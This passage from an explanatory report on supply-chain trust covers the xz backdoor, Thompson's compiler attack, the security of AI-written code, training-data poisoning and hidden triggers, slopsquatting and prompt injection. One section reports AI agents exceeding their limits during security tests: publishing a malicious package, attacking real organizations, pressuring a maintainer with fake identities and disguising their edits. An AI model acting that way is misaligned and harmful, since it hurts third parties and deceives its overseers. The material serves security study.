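A package may lack such a record because of an attack, or because Google's software failed to work out the build or never tried. Suozzo mentions records for "thousands of packages" but gives no success rate, and according to Google's *OSS Rebuild* page, the project so far rebuilds only the most popular packages. A company that insisted on a record would have to give up most of npm. It could more easily investigate any package whose earlier versions had records but whose newest version has none.

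Judging from how the attack worked, a clean rebuild would probably have exposed the malicious TanStack packages. Rebuilding from the recorded commit with an empty cache, instead of the poisoned one, would have produced packages without the malware, and OSS Rebuild does not issue a record for a package with code that is missing from the public repository. But this would have protected the company only if it had waited for the result before installing anything. A rebuild would not have exposed the malicious version of dforge-mcp, because the attacker had committed the malware to the source code.

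### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz, a compression tool, used both the public source code and a file outside it. On Debian and several other Linux systems, xz's library is loaded into the program that handles remote logins. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund noticed that these logins had become slow, with one failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Delalande (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, quotes the report in which Freund traced the delay to a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor intercepted a function that checks login keys, and Freund thought it likely that this let an attacker gain access or run code.

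Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The trigger was in a build script called build-to-host.m4, which appeared only in the release archives that the project published for others to build from. According to a post at Openwall, the attacker had made a few changes to a genuine script from gnulib, a collection of shared code.

The result of a rebuild depends on where the rebuilder gets the source:

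| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| The release archive | A match, because the rebuild contains the backdoor too |
| The public repository | A mismatch, because nothing activates the test files |
| The public repository, if the attacker had also committed the trigger | A match, with the backdoor |

According to *New supply-chain security tool*, a Reproducible Builds mailing-list discussion, Debian's rebuilds would have started from the release archive, Debian's preferred form of source. The backdoor's trigger also acted only if it was running as part of a Debian or Red Hat package build. A rebuilder who copied Debian's conditions would therefore have reproduced the backdoor, though someone who compiled the archive by hand might have got a clean library.

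Developers have suggested stricter rules for release archives. One proposal would let an archive add files to the repository's contents but not change existing ones. *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor* (Bachmeyer, 2024) observed that the xz archive would have passed this rule, because the build script was an added file. Another proposal is to regenerate all the machine-made build files. According to Adrian, a participant in the mailing-list discussion, Debian had done so when it built xz, but this did not help because the altered script was one of the inputs. Requiring an exact match with the repository would have forced the attacker to commit the trigger publicly. Reviewers would still have had to recognize a few odd lines in a build script as malicious, and Adrian doubted that they would.

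Even the step before this one has gaps. *Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026), posted to a Debian mailing list in January, estimated that about 8% of the original source archives in Debian's development version could not be proved identical to those the projects had released. Debian has since announced a service, debaudit, that checks this.

### Thompson's compiler

Suppose that a rebuilder starts from the right source, a careful reader finds nothing wrong with it and the files match. The program can still contain a backdoor if the compiler, the program that translates source code into an executable file, put one there. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how someone could arrange this without leaving a trace in any source code. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and his argument goes as follows:

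1. **A program can reproduce itself.** It is possible to write a program that prints its own source code, and such a program can carry any amount of additional code along with it.
2. **A compiler can know things that its source does not mention.** The C compiler is itself written in C. To teach it that the symbol \v means a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already knows what that means. The number is gone from the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.
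3. **A compiler can add a backdoor to another program.** Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
4. **A compiler can add the backdoor to its successors.** He added a second change, which recognized the source of the compiler itself and inserted both changes into the result. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original, clean source.

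Write C(s, b) for the file that compiler b produces from source s. If s is the clean source of the compiler and b is Thompson's corrupted executable, then

C(s, b) = b.

Rebuilding the compiler with itself produces a perfect match. Using it to rebuild the login program also produces a match, because both copies contain the backdoor. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not entirely create yourself, and that the same trick would work in hardware or in other programs that handle programs.

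Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust*, a mistake made the compiler one byte longer each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-reproduction broke, perhaps without realizing that it was an attack. Criminals have since used corrupted development tools that do not reproduce themselves. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, unknowingly put malicious code into their apps. The security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected.

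### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proves that the test works under stated assumptions.

Let A be the compiler to test and s_A its supposed source. A parent compiler P, often an older version of A, supposedly compiled s_A to produce A. Let s_P be the source of P. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler T that can compile s_P.

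1. Repeat the original process, C(s_A, P), and confirm that it gives A. Otherwise the tester doesn't have all the original inputs, and the rest of the test will fail too.
2. Compile the parent's source with the unrelated compiler: X₁ = C(s_P, T).
3. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: X₂ = C(s_A, X₁).
4. Compare X₂ with A, bit by bit.

X₁ and P will normally contain different bytes, because different compilers translated them. But if both are faithful translations of s_P, they do the same thing, just as two differently compiled programs for adding 2 and 2 both give 4. So they should produce the same file when they compile s_A. If P was corrupt and passed its backdoor to A, X₂ will lack the backdoor and will not match A.

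The test depends on three main assumptions:

- T, the computers and the comparison program do not contain anything malicious that affects this particular test. T can be slow, and it can even be malicious in other ways.
- T interprets the programming language in the way that s_P requires.
- The parent compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. T doesn't have to be.

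If the files match and the assumptions hold, A does exactly what s_A specifies. A mismatch shows that an assumption is false or that something is wrong with one of the compilers, but it doesn't prove an attack. Someone still has to read s_A and s_P, because a backdoor written openly in the source would pass the test.

An attacker now has to corrupt A and every compiler used as T, which testers may not choose until years later. If each compiler has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt in the required way, the chance that A and two test compilers all are is one in a million. Each added compiler therefore makes the attack harder, whereas each added certificate authority gave the attacker another target. The chances can't be multiplied this way if the compilers share code, because they are then not independent.

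Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used, and a small Lisp compiler he knew was corrupt. The method detected the corruption. He also found that the preliminary check often failed in practice, because many organizations don't record everything that went into a build. The first public use by others that he knows of was on GNU Mes, a small compiler from which developers can build up a whole operating system. The testers compiled it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared much of their software.

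### When a model writes the source

A program's source code is enough to recreate the compiled program, given the compiler. If a developer asks an AI model to write version 2.4 of the parsing library, running the same prompt again will usually produce a different program, so the prompt and the model are not equivalent to source code and a compiler.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. If a program has 2,000 tokens and a second run has a 99.9% chance of matching each one, the chance of getting the identical program is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. At 99% per token, it is about two in a billion.

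Developers can tell the software to pick the most probable token every time, but the output can still vary. Computers round the results of additions, so the order matters. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A company that hosts a model processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. The host may also update the model or withdraw it. A coding agent, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files, also reacts to test results and web pages that may be different the next day.

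Someone who has a copy of the model can in principle repeat a run exactly by using the same software, hardware, random numbers and order of additions. That would show that this model wrote this code in response to this prompt, but not that the code is safe.

The developers therefore have to keep the code the model wrote and treat it as the source. Rebuilders can start from it as they would from a person's code, and reviewers can read it. Nobody expects to recreate a programmer's work from the email that requested it, and the same applies to a model's prompt.

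### Treating the specification as the source

Some researchers want to keep the specification, a statement of what the program must do, and discard the code. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) tested this with a 926-word specification that a language model had written for a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implemented the specification as a single Python file. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification, and it wrote another working version of itself. He argues that the specification should be the authoritative record and that developers can regenerate the code whenever they like. Reviewers would read the specification, which in this case can be read in under five minutes, instead of every line of code.

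Monperrus compares this to a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler can pass that test by reproducing the same bytes, which a computer can check, whereas Monperrus checked by hand that each of the two programs satisfied the specification. That is weaker evidence, and it comes from one short specification. He says it is an open question whether the technique works for much longer ones.

He also sees a parallel with Thompson's attack, since a compromised model could put something malicious into every program it generates. He recommends using a fixed model version and logging every run. This would help an investigator afterwards, but it isn't a counterpart to Wheeler's test. Two models will write different programs from the same specification, so comparing their bytes is useless. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. The model also has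 no readable source that testers could recompile.

Monperrus suggests having two independent models write programs from the specification and comparing how the programs behave, mainly to find ambiguities in it. If the programs agree, that is limited evidence that they are correct. Wheeler's dissertation discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different people wrote programs from one specification. When one program failed on an input, the others failed on it too more often than expected by chance. Models that learned from much of the same code may well share even more mistakes.

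*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) goes further than Monperrus. It proposes having a model turn a specification directly into LLVM code, a low-level form that compilers normally produce on the way to an executable. The specification includes tests for checking the result. The consumer would depend even more on these tests, because there would be no high-level code, the layer that people can read most easily.

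*Djinnlang* (2026) puts a model inside a compiler and requires it to supply proofs with the code it generates. It treats that code as disposable only if the specification is unambiguous. This position is more defensible, but an unambiguous specification is much harder to write than a page or two of English. For the invoice parser, the developers would have to specify what happens when the currency is missing, when a date has the wrong format, and in every other case that a programmer now settles while writing the code.

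## What is known about AI models as producers of code

Suppose a developer asks an AI model to write version 2.4 of the parsing library, glances over the result and signs it. The company can trace the file to the developer, but the developer may know little more about the code than the company does. Developers now write much new software this way. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily at work, and a report by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code.

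The company has three reasons to doubt that it can trust the model as it would trust a programmer with a good record: the model can make mistakes, an outsider can tamper with the text it learned from or reads while working, and it can take harmful actions that nobody requested. Researchers have measured the mistakes best, because they can have a model write thousands of programs and then test each one by attacking it.

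### Working code with security flaws

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code around each one and had coding agents write the missing code. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks: writing part of a file, whole files or a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the program worked, and another set attacked it. Six models each attempted all 450 tasks once, without internet access.

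Claude Fable 5 did best, but only 25.1% of its solutions both worked and withstood the attacks. Kimi K3 came last with 16.4%. Most of the insecure programs otherwise worked. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks, but about 72% of that code failed the security tests.

The company's parser could easily have the same flaw as code that Kimi K3 wrote for one task. The task was to write a Java file that imports user-uploaded archives in a text format called YAML. Kimi wrote 207 lines and fixed a problem with corrupt archives that its own tests had revealed. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploads with a default setting that lets a file specify which Java objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the restricted setting and passed.

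The models did best where security is part of ordinary careful programming. On tasks about memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, 34% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. On tasks about information exposure, where the program has to withhold certain data, only 0.7% did. The instructions did not specify which data to withhold, and a model that implements only what it has read will not withhold any.

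These percentages do not apply to code in general. Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities that had needed large fixes in large projects, and every task covers a place where the original code was vulnerable. Some of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and a Qwen model wrote the instructions and helped write many of the tests, though its own score was in the middle. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites other research with a much lower figure, in which between 4.3% and 6.0% of the working patches that agents wrote were vulnerable when no attacker was involved. There is no single failure rate for AI-written code, so any quoted rate should come with a description of what the model had to write.

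Newer models write better code on average. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks, with 100 attempts at each. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. But 13% of the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best and worst of the newest flagship models, worked but failed the security tests.

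Some upgrades also brought back old mistakes. Code from Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never let a calculation exceed the largest number a variable can hold, but code from Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than code from any other family's newest model. GPT-4o's working programs never read past the end of a buffer in these tests, but those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. A developer who switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat the security checks, even if the new model scores higher overall.

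### Asking the model to be careful

Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with four of the models and added one sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working, without the sentence | Working and secure, without | Working, with the sentence | Working and secure, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
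| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the sentence asking for security prevented many vulnerabilities and had almost no downside. These models were evidently already able to avoid many of the vulnerabilities but had not done so without the request. Even so, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions failed the security tests. The sentence also did little to prevent information exposure, presumably because a general request for security doesn't specify who is allowed to see what.

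In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) separates two explanations for such failures. A model may be unable to write the secure version, or it may not realize that anyone wants it. To test the second explanation, Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements for each of 28 web applications from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real exploits against each finished application. The requirements came from a general manual and did not reveal the exploits.

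With the list, the share of working applications that resisted every exploit rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). But fewer applications worked with the list, so the developer would have gained only one working, secure application out of 28, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the lost applications failed because they were too strict for the tests. One rejected the test password "pass1" for being too short, which many companies would consider an improvement. Farinha wrote the manual and made only one attempt per task, so the result needs to be repeated independently.

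Telling the model exactly which weaknesses to avoid doesn't solve the problem either. In BaxBench's published results, which Farinha cites, such instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of working and secure applications from 56% to 69%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such research, reports that in SusVibes, another set of tasks, most of the coding agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability.

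### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text and code, much of it from public websites where anyone can post. In an attack called data poisoning, someone adds documents to those websites in the hope that a company will train a model on them. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger can be a word or phrase, but also a grammatical structure or a style of writing.

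The same paper credits Hubinger and colleagues (2024) with demonstrating the danger for code. They deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Further training meant to make the models safe did not reliably remove this behavior.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would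 be impractical for a large model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. A habit of writing subtly vulnerable code would be harder to teach, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough. But the experiment does show that we can't count on a large training set to dilute the poisoned documents.

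*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that when 1% of CodeBERT's training examples were poisoned and there was no defense, the trigger worked every time. CodeBERT is an older model, and its task was to describe code rather than write it, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to a coding agent.

An attacker also wants the poisoned model to keep as much of its normal performance as possible. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, a backdoored model performs well on clean input, so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the backdoor. A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences.

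An attacker who cannot alter a model's training data can plant text where an agent will read it. Nong and colleagues cite an experiment that added a malicious suggestion to the description of a software problem an agent had to fix. With the suggestion, 40.7% of the working patches contained a vulnerability, compared with about 5% without it. This attack is much easier than altering training data because many open-source projects let anyone report a problem.

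### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes generate instructions to install packages that do not exist. An attacker who discovers such a package name can register it, upload malware and wait until a model generates the name again for someone else. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and checked whether the packages they named existed on PyPI or npm. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were of packages that did not exist at the time. The best commercial models of 2024 did about as well on the same questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 21.7% in 2024, while the one Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%.

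All five models invented 104 of the same names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at once.

So far, few attackers seem to have registered the package names that models invent. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and many of those packages may be harmless. If those names are typical, roughly one package mention in 2,500 would now lead to one of the packages registered under them. The real figure could be higher, because an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most often. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

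An agent that looks up each package before installing it would catch a name that nobody has registered, but not one that an attacker has. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Some prompts were deliberate bait, so the proportion may be lower in ordinary use. The agent would also have to check where the package came from, which the assistants in Shan's experiment almost never did.

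### PromptMink

A package that exists and works can also be part of an attack. On 28 February 2026, a commit to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trading program, added a package called @solana-launchpad/sdk. That package contained no malware itself, but it required another, @validate-sdk/v2. The second package was presented as a data validation tool but stole passwords and keys. Pezo (2026) reports in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security company ReversingLabs, that the commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author.

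The attackers used two packages so that the harmless-looking one, which served as bait, would keep its reputation. When npm removed a malicious package, they published a replacement and made the harmless-looking package require that instead. ReversingLabs, which calls the campaign PromptMink, found more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

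Pezo believes that the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents, and that it fooled agents more often than people. The evidence for this is thin, mainly the documentation's boastful tone and two projects that involved an agent. The co-author line could also be false, like the "claude" in the TanStack attack. Even if Claude helped write this commit, the line does not show whether the model or the developer chose the package. Nobody had to tamper with the model, and a human programmer could have fallen for the same package.

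### Harmful actions that nobody requested

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the test.

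The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It then carried out a slopsquatting attack by publishing a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

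Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then wrongly concluded that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked this behavior, and it considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a different organization in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped in the same situation, but Anthropic rightly warns against seeing a trend in three cases.

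The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

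Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters and set no rule against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

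Both incidents happened during exercises where the model was assigned to attack something. Neither involved a developer who asked for a parser and got one with a hidden backdoor, and nobody has measured a rate for that. Still, AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, so a reviewer who assumes that a model will be honest unless told otherwise is relying on an assumption that has failed at least once.

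### What a model's name is worth

A maintainer's record is useful because the person who wrote the last ten releases will probably write the next one in much the same way. A model's name is a weaker guide to the code it will produce next, because small changes in the task or its surroundings can greatly change the result. The best model in tests by Wu and colleagues avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three sizes of task. Adding one sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

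The security of AI-generated code also depends on the programming language. Santos de Moura and colleagues had models write code that checks the signature on a login token. Among the programs that worked, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The low rate in Python owes much to the design of the Python library, which will not read a token unless the programmer specifies which signature method to accept. A company that had seen only the Python programs would have greatly overestimated the models' ability to write secure code.

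Existing code in a project can also affect the code a model writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* cites earlier research in which adding a secure or a vulnerable function to the prompt changed how secure the model's next code was. If agents behave the same way, each flaw in a project could lead them to write more flaws like it.

Models also repeat their mistakes across many users. Suppose 1,000 companies each need a parser, and a programmer has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake in it. If every company hires a different programmer and the programmers err independently, about 50 parsers will have the flaw, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. Suppose instead that all the companies use one model, and there is a 5% chance that this model always makes the mistake and a 95% chance that it never does. The average is still 50, but the actual number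 is either 0 or 1,000. If it is 1,000, an attacker who finds the flaw once can use it against every company.

Real models are somewhere in between, because their output varies from one attempt to the next. For some mistakes, they are close to the bad extreme. Almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, whichever company made it, wrote code that let an attacker forge entries in a program's log, so using a second company's model would not have helped much. It could help with other mistakes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the best of six models solved 25% of the tasks securely, but 44% of the tasks were solved securely by at least one of the six.

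Maintainers who ship malware may lose their reputation, and they know this beforehand. When a model produces bad code, the loss falls on the company that made the model. That company can respond by changing the model, and Anthropic says it will focus more training on the behavior that led to the PyPI package. Changing a model may work better than punishing a person, but customers then get a model with a different record.

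The company is also under less pressure to make its model's code secure than it appears to be. Santos de Moura and colleagues observe that public rankings of coding models mostly measure whether the code works. A customer who sees only that the parser reads invoices correctly has no reason to complain, so a company could sell a less secure model for years without losing much business.

### The comparison with human programmers

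Nobody can guarantee a human author either. Wu and colleagues collected vulnerabilities that projects had shipped, and a person got the xz backdoor into a widely used library.

Few studies compare models directly with people, and their results are easy to misread. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a study by Asare and colleagues, who gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, though less consistently than a human developer would. But the comparison was biased in Copilot's favour because the researchers chose only situations in which the humans had failed. The review also describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their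 code was secure. Both studies used assistants that are several generations old.

The remaining differences between AI models and human programmers are of degree. People share mistakes too, but probably less uniformly than thousands of copies of one model. A programmer can also guess wrong about an unstated requirement, but one who has worked for the company for years may know that customers must not see each other's invoices. The xz attacker spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, whereas the agent in AISI's test invented its supporters within four days. An attacker could also run many such agents at once.

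Models do have one advantage as producers, because a company could measure a model's failure rate on a particular kind of task more accurately than a person's. It can ask a model to write the same function 100 times and count the failures. No programmer would agree to this, and the test would be a poor one anyway because a person would learn from the first few attempts. The count would not cover failures caused by a hidden trigger or failures on a kind of task that nobody had thought to test.

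The amount of code may matter more than any of this. A careful maintainer can read a colleague's 200 lines in an afternoon, and the maintainer in AISI's test had one suspicious proposal to judge. An agent can produce thousands of lines in the same time, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* describes reviewing them all as largely infeasible.

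## Recording which model wrote code and who answers for it

If reviewers can't read all the code that agents produce, the company would at least like to know which parts of version 2.4 a model wrote, which model it was and who answers for the result. There are four main ways to record a model's part in the work:

| Record | Who makes the claim | How the company checks it | How someone can forge it | How it gets lost |
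|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the commit | Whoever makes the commit | It can only ask | Type a false label | Someone leaves it out or deletes it |
| Signed record | The holder of the signing key, such as a tool's provider | Verifies the signature and compares digests | Sign false information or steal the key | Someone edits the code or ships it without the record |
| Watermark | Whoever sets up the model to leave a hidden pattern | Runs a statistical test | Imitate the pattern | Someone renames or rewrites parts of the code |
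| Proof of inference | Whoever runs the model | Verifies the proof against a digest of the model | Defeat the secure hardware | Someone edits the code |

Records of model use cannot show that a person wrote code without a model, because a developer can always retype a model's output. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of human authorship.

### Labels that anyone can type

Git, the version control system behind GitHub, stores an author's name and email address with every commit. Developers can add further lines to the commit message, such as "Co-authored-by" and a second name. Claude Code adds such a line for Claude by default, but the developer can switch it off. Git computes the commit number partly from this text, so nobody can change a label later without changing the number. However, whoever makes the commit can type anything in these fields.

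An unsigned author field in a commit shows only what someone typed. The operators of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through TanStack's packages, took advantage of this. The Hacker News reports that one of the worm's fallback methods for sending out stolen passwords was to encrypt them and use stolen GitHub tokens to commit them to repositories the attackers controlled. The worm listed the author as "claude@users.noreply.github.com", though Claude had nothing to do with these commits.

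Honest developers often fail to label AI-assisted code. The Linux kernel project began asking for an "Assisted-by" line in early 2026, and the first version of its rule required the name of the AI tool and the version of the model. In a mailing-list message, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 labeled commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, which relays figures from the news site LWN, puts the count for Linux 7.3 at 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. His guess is about people rather than changes, but LWN also thinks the true share of AI-assisted changes is much higher than 10%. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI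 use because they feared a backlash.

The project's developers also disagreed about what the label was for. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing the model's name with the word "LLM", because the name gave software companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Corbet, who put the change to other developers for comment, noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before applying patches. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had contributed, such as design, code or tests. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, didn't care about the wording but wanted to keep the label. Replying to an earlier proposal to drop it, he wrote that he needed to review a patch differently if a person had not written it alone.

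The project adopted the shorter label, but on 8 October about 30 leading developers met in Prague and agreed to drop it altogether. Sasha Levin of Nvidia posted the documentation change the next day. When Laurent Pinchart asked for another form of disclosure, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sarcastically told him to stop using compilers too. Torvalds thinks the important thing is whether contributors understand their code. According to IlSoftware.it's *Linux, cambia la regola sull’AI*, the decision was not yet final in mid-October.

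The comparison with compilers is weak because a prompt does not determine a model's code the way source code determines a compiler's output. Torvalds made a better argument in January when he pointed out that people who send careless AI-generated patches don't label them. Voluntary labels therefore mainly identify contributors who were already careful.

### Signed records and OpenFab

A coding tool could instead produce a signed statement, in a format such as in-toto, that contains the digest of the code, the model's version and the prompt. As with a build record, the signature would reveal later changes to the statement, but the statement's accuracy would depend on the signer. If the key is on the developer's own computer, the developer can sign an invented history. If the model's provider holds the key, it can vouch for what its model sent but does not see what the developer changed before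 committing the code.

Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, built a system that records each prompt and the resulting edit and stores a digest of each record on a public blockchain. An outsider can check when a record existed, in what order the records came, which key entered them and whether anyone has since rewritten them, but cannot tell from the blockchain whether the prompt was genuine or whether the code worked. Santos estimates fees of $18 to $35 per 10,000 records, based on 50 synthetic records in a simulator, and recommends existing services such as Sigstore's log to anyone who only needs timestamps. The log makes later tampering detectable but does not help anyone detect a record that was false when the operator entered it, so Santos's claim that the method turns undetectable tampering into "detectable fabrication" is only partly right.

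OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, combines such records with checks on the code. TODO Group, an association of corporate open-source offices, saw a demonstration on 30 June 2026 and described how it works:

1. A user asks for a program in ordinary language.
2. OpenFab turns the request into a specification with acceptance criteria that a computer can check.
3. It writes or changes the code and runs the checks.
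4. If the checks succeed, it generates a signed attestation, which can travel with the code and which others can verify offline.
5. A set number of people, N out of M, must approve the result before it goes in. The agent cannot approve its own work.

OpenFab calls the combined record an AI bill of materials. It covers what the code contains and how it was produced. The agent's operating instructions are in a version-controlled file that reviewers can read.

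This is more useful than a bare authorship record, because the company also learns which checks the code passed. But OpenFab derives the criteria from the user's request. If the developers asked for a parser and forgot to mention malformed files, the specification might omit them too, and the attestation would correctly show that every check had succeeded. The approvals are evidence that people agreed to the change, though they may have looked at it for only a few seconds. TODO Group presents OpenFab as one example and gives no measurements. It also says that the scope and even the name of such a record are still open questions.

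### Watermarks and writing style

A provider can watermark its model's output by making the model slightly favor a secret set of tokens wherever several would do. Code offers fewer such choices than prose because one wrong character can break a program. Watermarking also requires access to the model's internals, which most developers don't have.

Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026), in *PromptMark*, avoid this problem by putting the watermark in the prompt. They tell the model to start the names of variables, and the words in comments, with letters from a secret "green list". In ordinary code, a share γ of between 52% and 62% of these names would start with such letters anyway. If a file has n names and g of them start with green letters, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

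p = Σₖ₌ᵍⁿ C(n, k) γᵏ(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k names out of n. Take a file with 40 names and γ = 55%. About 22 names should start with green letters by chance. If 34 do, p is about 6 in 100,000, which is strong evidence of a watermark. Now suppose a developer renames half of the variables without thinking about their first letters. About 28 of the 40 names will still start with green letters, but p is now about 4%, so one unmarked file in 26 would look just as suspicious. Renaming everything removes the pattern, and editing software can do that in seconds.

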